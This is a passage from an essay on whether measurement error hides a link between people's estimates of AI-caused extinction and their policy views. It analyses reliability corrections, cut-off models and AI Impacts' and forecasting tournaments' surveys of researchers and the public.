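But averaging may also change what a survey measures. The average of twenty questions about the economy reflects a general leaning to the left or right, which unsurprisingly predicts votes. The average of twenty questions about AI, covering jobs, surveillance and weapons as well as extinction, would reflect a general dislike of AI, so it wouldn't show whether the probability people give to extinction affects their policy views. Asking only about extinction would avoid this, but a respondent who has just typed 5% may give the same answer again.

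### When the errors aren't random

The correction depends on errors in extinction estimates being independent of errors in policy answers, and they may not be. Respondents who have just read a frightening article, for example, might give a higher estimate than usual and also ask for stricter laws than usual. This would create a correlation even if people's lasting beliefs had nothing to do with their policy views. If it accounted for all of the observed 0.15, the correction would raise the correlation to 0.28 when the true value is zero.

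Repeated errors cause the opposite problem. The correction can't make up for Hana's 5%, for example, because she gives the same answer every time. Giglio and colleagues acknowledge that if clients made the same mistake in both measures of their forecasts, the corrected slope of 1.18 would still be too low, though closer to the truth than 0.69. They thought this unlikely to explain much. In one check, the slopes were about the same for people who took a long time over the survey and people who rushed it.

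Percentages also can't go below zero, so someone who believes the chance is 0.1% can answer five points too high but not five points too low. For people with beliefs this low, errors push the estimate up on average, and the size of the error depends on the belief. Using ranks or logarithms instead of raw percentages reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Using ranks instead of percentages can greatly change the corrected correlation. With raw percentages, it was 0.62 for the seven people. With ranks, the correlations with support were 0.79 and 0.61 in the two interviews, an average of 0.70, and the rank correlation between interviews was 0.50. Dividing the average by √0.50 gives 0.98, an almost perfect correlation. The answers are the same, but Gita's 50% counts for much less in the ranks. Seven people are far too few for either figure to mean much, but a larger survey with skewed answers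 could have the same problem.

A few extreme answers also lowered the slope among the investors. When Giglio and colleagues kept only people who expected a return between 0% and 15%, which removed about 10% of the answers, the slope rose from 0.69 to 1.16. That is almost as much as it rose after correcting for measurement error.

### Why the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by the square root of the reliabilities, which researchers have to estimate from a sample. When the reliabilities are close to zero, a small error in estimating them can become a large error in the result.

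Suppose the pollster in the invented survey interviews 1,000 people twice. If the true reliability of the estimates is 0.4, the measured reliability will usually be between 0.35 and 0.45. With an observed correlation of 0.15, the corrected correlation will then be between 0.27 and 0.30. If the true reliability is 0.09, the measured reliability will usually be between 0.03 and 0.15, and the corrected correlation could be anything from 0.46 to more than 1.

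A correlation above 1 is impossible, but the formula can produce one. For the seven people's ranks, the first interview alone gives 0.79 / √0.50, or 1.11. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises researchers to report such results as 1.0. It would be more sensible to treat them as a sign that the reliability estimate is too uncertain to use.

The correction also enlarges the sampling error, so the corrected correlation is higher but less precise. In a survey of 1,000 people, an observed correlation of 0.15 ranges from about 0.09 to 0.21 with its margin of error. The range becomes 0.17 to 0.40 after correcting for reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.7.

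Schumacker also summarises cautions by the psychologist Paul Muchinsky, who warns that correcting a correlation doesn't improve the measures or help them predict anything. He adds that researchers shouldn't compare corrected correlations directly with uncorrected ones or use them in ordinary significance tests. A government that wants to know who will support a law has only people's noisy answers, so the uncorrected 0.15 is the relevant figure. The corrected 0.28 is relevant to whether people's underlying beliefs about extinction and views on regulation are related.

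According to Muchinsky, the correction can also show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because two things are really unrelated. For extinction estimates, this is true only if respondents have a belief for the survey to measure.

### When there is no belief to measure

In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues their answers changed so haphazardly that he thought many people had no opinion and were picking an answer to be polite or to get through the interview. He called these answers "non-attitudes". Ansolabehere and colleagues replied to this tradition by arguing that single questions make voters look less consistent than they are.

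Non-attitudes seem even more likely with extinction from AI, which voters hear about far less than about taxes and schools. If nobody had a belief about it, reliability would be zero, the formula would divide by zero, and there would be no hidden correlation to recover.

More plausibly, some people have a settled belief and others don't. In another invented survey of 1,000 people, 400 have a firm belief about extinction and report it exactly, and among them the correlation between that belief and support for regulation is 0.6. The other 600 pick a number at random. For simplicity, both groups have the same average and spread on both questions, and the answers about regulation contain no error.

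When the pollster repeats the survey, the 400 give the same answers and the 600 give new ones, so the correlation between the two rounds is 0.4. The correlation between estimates and support in the whole sample is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The correction gives 0.24 / √0.4, or 0.38, which is too low for the 400 people with beliefs and too high for the 600 without any.

A very different public would produce the same results. If all 1,000 people had a real belief that correlated with support at 0.38, and all of them reported it with a lot of noise, the pollster would again find a correlation of 0.4 between the rounds and 0.24 between estimates and support. Averaging each person's answers over many interviews wouldn't distinguish the two publics, because the correlation with support would be 0.38 in both. The pollster would have to look at how individual people's answers vary, since everyone's answers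 change in this public, while in the other 400 people never change their answer and 600 change theirs a lot.

The difference affects how much a better questionnaire could help reveal the link. Clearer questions would reduce the noise if everyone has a belief. They can't measure beliefs that people don't have, but they could help the pollster identify people without a belief and analyse them separately, for example by asking whether each figure was a real estimate.

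Among the investors, the corrected slope rose with confidence, from 0.81 for people with little or no confidence in their forecasts to 1.23 for those with moderate confidence and 1.45 for the extremely confident. Even the least confident investors' forecasts were somewhat related to the shares they held, so their answers weren't pure guesses. But everyone in that study had savings to invest and a reason to think about the market, while most people have never had to make a decision that depended on the probability of extinction.

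People without a probability in mind may still have a settled feeling about AI. Someone might have feared AI for years but pick a different percentage each time an interviewer asks. Correcting or averaging the percentages would show no link for this person, even though fear could be why they want strict laws. A pollster would learn more by asking how worried they are, as long as the question specified extinction.

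## The view that the link is weak however well it is measured

Even if people could state exactly how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction, we might learn little about which laws they want. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% may both find it intolerable and support the same law, while two people who put it at 5% may disagree because one of them expects AI to cure cancer. If so, better surveys would measure beliefs more accurately, but the correlation with policy views would still be weak.

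The closest thing to a direct measurement is a July 2018 survey of 395 Americans by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reported in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*. Respondents estimated the percentage chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, then rated from 0 to 10 how much the government should prioritise preventing it. The correlations between estimate and priority were 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, although the median estimate rose from 1% for 50 years to 20% for 500 years. These figures cover extinction from any cause, not just AI, and the intern didn't correct them for measurement error.

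### One cut-off for everyone

If even a small chance of extinction justifies action, everyone whose estimate is above that chance should want to act. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) calculates what avoiding such a risk is worth. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million in setting safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. That is more than US output per person, about $85,000 a year. Jones counts only people already alive, and including future generations would raise the figure.

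Suppose a law would cost each person $5,000 and remove one tenth of the extinction risk.

| Extinction estimate | Value of the law per person | Supports the law? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | No |
| 1% | $10,000 | Yes |
| 20% | $200,000 | Yes |

The law is worth twice its cost to the person at 1% and 40 times its cost to the person at 20%, but both simply say yes. Only people below the cut-off say no:

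cut-off = cost per person / (share of risk removed × value of a life) = $5,000 / (0.1 × $10 million) = 0.5%

A cheaper law has a lower cut-off. The next table shows how the seven invented people would judge four laws that each cut the risk by a tenth but differ in cost, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0.

| Cost per person | Cut-off | Who supports it | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
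| $500 | 0.05% | All seven | Can't be calculated | Can't be calculated |
| $5,000 | 0.5% | All but Ana | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| $30,000 | 3% | Dev, Ewa, Finn and Gita | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| $300,000 | 30% | Gita | 0.92 | 0.61 |

In every row, people's answers follow exactly from their estimates, yet the correlation can be 0.31 or 0.92 depending on the cost of the law. For the cheapest law there is no correlation, because everyone gives the same answer.

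In a large survey, the highest possible rank correlation between an estimate and a yes-or-no answer is √(3 × p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of people below the cut-off. That is 0.87 if p is 50%, 0.38 if it is 5% and 0.17 if it is 1%. A shared cut-off therefore produces a weak correlation only if nearly everyone is on the same side of it. Even if the only opponents of a law were the 13% or so who gave an estimate of zero in the June 2023 poll, the rank correlation would be 0.58. For the link to be weak, many people at zero would have to support the law too, perhaps because they worry about jobs, fraud or surveillance.

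The cut-off argument also works better for questions about whether to act than for questions about how much to do. In Jones's model, if spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, the US should spend 15.8% of its GDP each year for a decade to reduce a 1% extinction risk, and 8.3% to reduce a 0.5% risk. Doubling the risk therefore nearly doubles the ideal budget, which is zero only for risks below about 0.24%. If people reasoned like this, their extinction estimates would predict how much they wanted to spend on safety, even if they all supported a modest law.

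Real people may adjust to a risk's probability less than they should. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds of a game, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing their whole bonus and being unable to earn more. Every £0.02 they invested halved the risk in that round. They invested too much against small risks and too little against others, so their spending seems to have responded too weakly to the probability. Losing a bonus is very different from human extinction, but these participants didn't have to put a vague belief into numbers, so the mistake can't come from a badly worded survey question.

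### Different cut-offs for different people

People probably don't share a cut-off. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. Participants put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. They thought preventing extinction deserved far more resources, but said the chance would need to be around 30% for prevention to be the very highest priority. Both figures are US medians, according to *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a preprint of the same research.

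For the question of whether extinction should be the top priority, the typical cut-off is well above the typical estimate. If everyone used a cut-off of 30%, somebody who moved from 1% to 20% still wouldn't make extinction their top priority. With the $5,000 law, the same move made no difference because both estimates were already high enough. Coleman and colleagues also found that reasoned arguments did little to change how important people thought extinction prevention was compared with other issues.

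However, respondents had to come up with the 30% figure, just as they did their risk estimates. Someone who uses big numbers freely may estimate the risk at 20% and set their cut-off at 50%, while someone who prefers small numbers may say 1% and 3%. The first person's estimate is 20 times higher, but both estimates fall below the person's own cut-off. If many people are like this, estimates will predict priorities poorly because of how people use percentages rather than because of their values.

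Economic models suggest that cut-offs would differ even if everyone handled numbers perfectly. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone, and calculates the highest chance worth taking. Growiec and Prettner do a similar calculation for growth of 30% a year.

Both answers depend on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so growth can raise wellbeing without limit. Above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, and even infinite wealth can't make up for a large chance of extinction.

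| Risk aversion | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jones: 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

The two models' results differ by a factor of about 4,000 at a risk aversion of 2. Growiec and Prettner's assumptions seem to place people today so close to the ceiling that faster growth adds almost nothing. Their text also gives 0.0028% for a risk aversion of 1.5, but their table gives 0.0028 as a proportion, or 0.28%.

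In Jones's model, two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% can disagree about whether to go ahead with AI. Someone with a risk aversion of 1 should want to go ahead, while someone with a risk aversion of 2 should narrowly prefer to stop, because their cut-off is 4.9%. If the second person also expects AI to halve the death rate, their cut-off rises to 29% and they should want to go ahead too. What they expect of AI's medical benefits then matters more than whether they put the risk at 5% or 20%. Jones also expects people with different incomes to feel very differently about AI, since poor people gain more from growth and have more reason to gamble.

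To see how much this could weaken the link, suppose that each person supports a law if their estimate is above their own cut-off, and that estimates and cut-offs are unrelated. Measure both on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, and let s_e be the standard deviation of the estimates and s_c that of the cut-offs. The correlation between people's estimates and how far they are above or below their cut-offs is then:

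r = s_e / √(s_e² + s_c²)

If estimates and cut-offs vary equally, r is 0.71. If cut-offs vary three times as much, r is 0.32, or about 0.25 if the pollster records only yes or no and half the people say yes. In Growiec and Prettner's table, raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 lowers the cut-off about 39,000-fold, or 4.6 tenfold steps. The seven people's estimates span a factor of 500, or 2.7 tenfold steps. If the standard deviations of cut-offs and estimates had the same ratio, r would be about 0.5, which is a fairly strong link. Differences in values could make the link weak, but only if they were larger than this comparison suggests. Nobody seems to have measured how widely the public's cut-offs vary, and a median of 30% doesn't show the spread.

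### When most people already agree

Extinction estimates can't predict much if nearly everyone gives the same answer about policy, as in the German telephone survey, where 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Opinion about preventing extinction in general may be similarly uniform. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) describes a preliminary study in which most people thought that human extinction would be very bad and that governments should invest in preventing it.

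Suppose extinction estimates have a correlation of 0.30 with how strongly people support a law, and strength of support follows a bell curve. If half of people say yes to the law, the correlation between estimates and yes-or-no answers is 0.24. That correlation falls to 0.18 if 90% say yes and 0.10 if 98% do.

Part of this loss comes from the question rather than from public opinion. Among the 90% who say yes, some may want a light licensing scheme and others a total ban, and asking how strict the law should be would separate them. It would not help if nearly everyone wanted the same licensing scheme. Respondents to the 2018 survey used the whole of its 0 to 10 slider, with 20 choosing 0 and 36 choosing 10, so a lack of variation doesn't explain its weak correlations. One reader objected that people want more things prioritised than is realistic and might have given similar answers about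 education or healthcare. If so, the slider partly measured how much people want the government to do in general.

### Agreeing on laws while disagreeing about risk

People may also support the same measures for different reasons. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger described a project that brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups also estimated the chance of a wider set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, which included AI causing the population to fall by half or more along with a large drop in wellbeing. The concerned group put this at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

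Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, thought this pointed to "taking lots of the same precautions", though one group might find them less urgent. She inferred that from the forecasts, and a sceptic who expects trouble in 500 years might prefer to leave the precautions to later generations. But a survey that asked only about extinction by 2100 would make the two groups look much further apart than they are. Measuring that probability better wouldn't fix this, because the sceptics worry about a later period and a broader set of outcomes.

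How much a person's extinction estimate affects their view of a law should also depend on the law. A pause in AI development delays its benefits whether or not AI is dangerous, so a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% has good reason to oppose it. A liability rule makes AI companies pay for the damage their systems cause, so they would pay little if AI is harmless. The sceptic can accept the rule as a sensible way to deal with fraud and accidents, and someone who puts the risk at 25% can support it because it makes companies more careful. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so the more worried person might think the rule too weak, but would probably still prefer it to nothing. We therefore expect extinction estimates to predict support for a pause much better than support for liability.

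### How noise could hide these patterns

People who blame measurement error can accept all of these arguments and still say that the surveys don't confirm them. Each argument predicts a particular relation between estimates and support, but noisy answers can make one relation look like another. If everyone shares a low cut-off, support should jump at the cut-off and then stay level. If cut-offs vary, support should rise gradually. If nearly everyone wants the law, support should be high at every estimate.

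Suppose 200 people believe the chance of extinction is 0.1%, 400 believe it is 5% and 400 believe it is 30%. Support for a law is 20% in the lowest group and 80% in the other two. Suppose also that three people in ten give a neighbouring answer by mistake, and that those in the middle group are equally likely to choose the higher or the lower answer.

| Answer | Support by true belief | Support by stated estimate |
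|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 38% |
| 5% | 80% | 72% |
| 30% | 80% | 80% |

A pollster would see support rise from 38% to 72% to 80% and might conclude that people have different cut-offs. A public that answered without error and whose support really rose gradually would produce the same figures.

The 2018 survey has the same problem. Its correlation of 0.18 would rise to 0.34 if corrected with the reliabilities from the earlier invented survey, 0.4 for the estimates and 0.7 for the policy views. About 49 of the 395 respondents volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction, so the answers probably contain a good deal of noise. But nobody asked the respondents the same questions again, so we can't tell whether the true correlation is nearer to 0.2 or 0.4.

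Comparing several laws gives a better test, because random error in the estimates shrinks their correlation with support for every law by the same proportion. In the April 2023 poll, extinction ratings predicted support for a pause more robustly than support for a federal regulator. Noise in the ratings alone can't explain that difference, because both comparisons use the same ratings. We would expect the difference if most people want some regulation whatever they think about extinction, but only the more worried want a pause. It could also arise because the regulator question measured people's views more coarsely.

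## The view that experts' and forecasters' estimates are sound enough to use

Most people who answer public polls about AI extinction have probably never thought about the question before. Defenders of extinction estimates can accept that these answers are unreliable and still trust AI researchers and practised forecasters to give better estimates, because researchers know the technology and forecasters use probabilities all the time.

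Some specialists seem to understand what their numbers mean. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high, whereas Lina Khan had offered 15% as an optimist. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half and compared it to a coin toss, so he doesn't seem to have meant that he had no idea.

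Surveys of larger groups partly support this view. Researchers' typical estimate has stayed between 5% and 10% since 2016, and changes in wording have moved it by a factor of about two. But a change of format moved the public's median estimate 600,000-fold, and nobody seems to have tried the same change with researchers. The published results also don't show whether researchers who give higher estimates want stricter policies.

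### Three wordings of one question

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023. The team contacted everyone they could find who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 responded.

Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers include disempowerment as well as extinction.

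| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet researchers gave extinction from loss of control a higher probability, as they had in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests this might just be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

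Most people give round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. If slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or more, the median is 10%, but if slightly fewer than half do, it is likely to be 5%. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the question. The 51.4% must be for the question about losing control, the only one with a median of 10%. If about ten of its 661 respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, its median would also have been below 10%.

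This explains why the median doubled, but not why the mean was higher, because a mean doesn't jump between round numbers. In 2022 the mean was 4.8 points higher for the question about losing control, but only about 150 people had answered each question. Based on the published standard deviations, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points (19.4% against 16.2%), but with so many more respondents, chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. Researchers therefore probably give higher estimates when a question names a specific danger, much as YouGov's respondents were more concerned about AI ending humanity than about human extinction in general. The effect is modest, though, since the higher mean in 2023 was only 1.2 times the lower one.

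Nearly every respondent also answered a question that assumed machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for the extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. We would expect a mean of at least 16.2%, because the category is no narrower than extinction or disempowerment and the question assumes very powerful AI. People may give disaster a lower probability when they also have to divide the 100% among four other outcomes.

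### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

The same researchers were less consistent about dates. Grace and colleagues asked half of them for the year by which there would be a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other half for the chance of this happening within a given number of years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

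Another comparison produced an even larger gap. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but suggest that it may partly come from having only the respondents who forecast occupations think through particular jobs first.

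Grace and colleagues conclude that if unimportant changes in wording greatly change people's answers, even the average answer isn't an accurate guide to the truth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also lists these framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

These results weaken the idea that expertise protects people from the effects of question format. But they only show that format changed how high the estimates were overall. Because each respondent saw only one version of the question, the published results can't show whether format also changed which respondents gave higher estimates than others.

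### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the findings, the organisation sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

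The mean answer to the general question, about future AI advances, was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The median had doubled in just over a year, but the mean had risen by only 2.1 points. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median was again just above the divide. A headline saying that researchers' fears had doubled would be misleading, because the median could fall back to 5% if a few more people gave that answer next time.

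The fairly stable averages are good evidence that researchers as a group aren't answering at random. They don't show how reliable each researcher's answer is, because measuring that requires two answers from the same person.

AI Impacts may already have something close to that, because nearly everyone answered both a question about extinction and the question about five outcomes. The correlation between each person's two answers would roughly show how much of the variation is noise. Because the questions differ, the correlation would probably understate reliability, unless people remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

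### Whether a researcher's 5% means 5%

AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the suspicion that people who say 5% mean something much smaller. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5%. If so, Hana, the invented person who believes the chance is one in a million but says 5%, would be unusual among researchers.

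The 2022 results support this argument. A quarter of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%, while about 13% of the public said zero in Rethink Priorities' extinction poll the following year. The questions were different, but researchers who think the danger is negligible seem willing to say so.

AI Impacts also argues that if 5% really means a tiny number, we would have to explain the higher answers too. Does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? It would be strange for many researchers to put the risk above 10% while hardly any put it around 5%. This is a good argument against treating every 5% as a figure of speech, although some could still be.

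AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that changing them would not affect the median and would affect the mean very little. The imprecision could affect a correlation with policy views more, because researchers with very different beliefs would give the same answer.

Finally, if careful thought about rare events led people to radically lower estimates, researchers who had thought more about the subject should give lower numbers. In 2023, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, while those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median of 5%. But Grace and colleagues note, when discussing a related question, that people may think more about a danger because they were already worried about it, so we can't tell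 from these figures whether thinking raised anyone's estimate.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested the effect of reflection more directly, because participants had months to exchange arguments. AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' median estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

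The experts' median was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end. If one side had misread the scale, months of discussion would probably have revealed the mistake. The gap therefore looks like a real disagreement about AI. The superforecasters' median moved little, so their group, at least, seems to have had a fairly settled view.

The tournament also shows that practised forecasters can express small chances. Their median estimate was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which isn't an answer people give when choosing between 0, 1 and 5. Leaving out seven people who said zero, the middle 90% of estimates from experts and superforecasters ran from about one in a million to 37%. Estimates this spread out give a researcher a much better chance of detecting a link with policy views than a sample in which half the people say 5% or 10%.

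It is harder to say whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known within a few years at most, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. AI experts know more about the technology, but Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the AI researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at forecasting.

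This disagreement should matter for policy. The cut-off for supporting the imaginary law, which costs each person $5,000 and removes a tenth of the risk, was a 0.5% chance of extinction. The typical AI expert, at 3%, should support the law, and the typical superforecaster, at 0.38%, should narrowly oppose it. If the two groups had the same opinion of the law, their policy views would not be based on their probability estimates.

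In the 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the institute had not yet asked either group for "1 in X" estimates with reference events. Neither group seems to have been tested that way since. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to AI researchers, though they think expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. AI Impacts replies that the effect had appeared only once, as far as it knew, and that even if it were widespread, we wouldn't know which format was more reliable. Both points are fair, but the strongest objection to public estimates remains untested on experts.

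Superforecasters would be the more interesting group to test because they are used to working with fractions of a percent. If their answers also fell to one in millions, low numeracy couldn't be the main reason for the public's drop. If their answers barely changed, that would support the idea that practice makes probability estimates meaningful.

### Who answers these surveys

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* opens with headlines about the 2023 survey, which all reported, in effect, that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But AI Impacts admits that it doesn't know how much of that probability is for literal extinction rather than disempowerment, and that some researchers mentioned other disasters in their written comments. The questions also didn't specify how capable the AI would be or exactly how it would kill people, so two researchers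 who both answered 5% may have had very different events in mind.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part in surveys. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded, and about 10% did in the fourth survey. If most of those who didn't respond thought the risk was negligible, the true median would be far below 5%.

AI Impacts replies that its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and that it paid people $50 to take part so that those with no special interest would also have a reason to answer. Anyone who opened the survey and left without answering saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the median estimate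 would still have been 5%.

The most convincing reply is that researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, and they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they feared AI extinction. At most 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, so committed safety researchers probably don't determine the result.

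Some of the bias may even lower the surveys' extinction estimates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio reports that the fourth survey probably has too few people from leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts recruits from.

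Response bias would affect a correlation with policy views differently from a median. If researchers with estimates near zero didn't respond, the respondents' estimates would be more alike, and the correlation would usually be weaker than among all researchers. A strong correlation in such a sample would be hard to attribute to who took part.

### Worries that researchers name themselves

Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This appears to be the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts criticises in its *FAQ*. AI Impacts says that the survey had a response rate of only 4%, that it left out about 20% of the completed questionnaires, and that its method for choosing whom to invite was unclear.

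Even if the 3% is accurate, it doesn't contradict the extinction estimates. A researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still name false information as the main concern, because false information is already spreading. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought powerful AI with badly set goals did.

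The Argument's poll of voters found a similar contrast, with about 7% of those who thought AI extinction likely listing AI as one of their top two issues. If the two surveys of researchers covered similar people, at most about 6% of the researchers who gave at least a 10% chance (3 of every 51) would name existential risk first. So experts may also separate how likely they think extinction is from how high it ranks among their concerns.

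### Researchers' estimates and the policies they prefer

AI Impacts asks researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Their answers are close to policy views, though someone could prefer slower progress and still oppose a government pause.

| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
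| Median estimate, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Prefer slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Prefer much slower progress | 5% | 9% |
| Prefer faster progress | 38% | 34% |
| Want more AI safety research | 70% | 72% |

The median estimate doubled while the share who preferred slower progress hardly changed. The mean estimate also hardly changed, which weakens this apparent evidence against a link. Support for much slower progress nearly doubled, which could mean that the most worried researchers had become more determined. But the two samples contained different people, so we can infer little about individuals from either change.

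Neither account of the results includes the share of researchers with high estimates who preferred slower progress. In the fourth survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and 34% preferred slower progress. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 17% would have given a high estimate without preferring slower progress. The correlation between the two answers could be from −0.73 to 0.70.

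We shouldn't expect it to be near the top of that range, because researchers often expect great benefits as well as great risks. In 2023, 68.3% thought good outcomes of very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and an enormous improvement in human life at 40% may well want faster progress.

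A smaller poll shows the same combination of views. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and about 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. At least 24% therefore saw the risk as plausible but did not want a slowdown. The sample is too small to show much about researchers in general.

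Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closer to relating experts' beliefs about risk to what they want done. The 111 AI experts he surveyed fell into two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. The camps differed on how important AI safety is, but 78% of all the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing with that statement doesn't imply support for any particular law.

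People with high estimates can reach different conclusions. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe that his work there directly reduced the risks. Irving, whose estimate is higher, thinks the heads of AI companies don't go far enough when they call for a slower pace, and that the companies could simply stop on their own. As we would expect, Irving has both the higher estimate and the stricter view on policy, but two people can't establish a pattern.

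AI Impacts could check its 2023 survey data for a link between extinction beliefs and policy views. It asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and nearly all of them must also have given an extinction estimate, so each person's two answers can be compared.

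## How large the error is, and which studies could settle the dispute

Whether measurement error hides a link between extinction estimates and policy views depends on how repeatable the estimates are and whether their errors are random. Nobody has established either, and the usual correction works only if the errors are random.

No published survey seems to have asked the public for an extinction estimate, waited a few weeks and asked again. In the closest poll, most people gave the same answer twice, but the second answer came within minutes and after they had read an argument. Answers to other probability questions suggest that error in extinction estimates would weaken their correlation with policy views but not hide most of it. Experiments that make people more afraid of AI also tend to increase support for a pause, but we can't tell how much of that increase comes from a higher extinction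 estimate.

### Two answers with an argument in between

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Nathan Young and a colleague asked how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". People typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. They then read one of eleven short arguments about AI risk, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again.

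The mean estimate was 24% and the median 11%, close to the 26% and 15% that Rethink Priorities found in June 2023 for extinction alone. In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer both times, 20% gave a higher answer the second time and 15% gave a lower one. The average rose by about 1.3 points. Young and his colleague call the project "small and scrappy" and say they didn't analyse it carefully.

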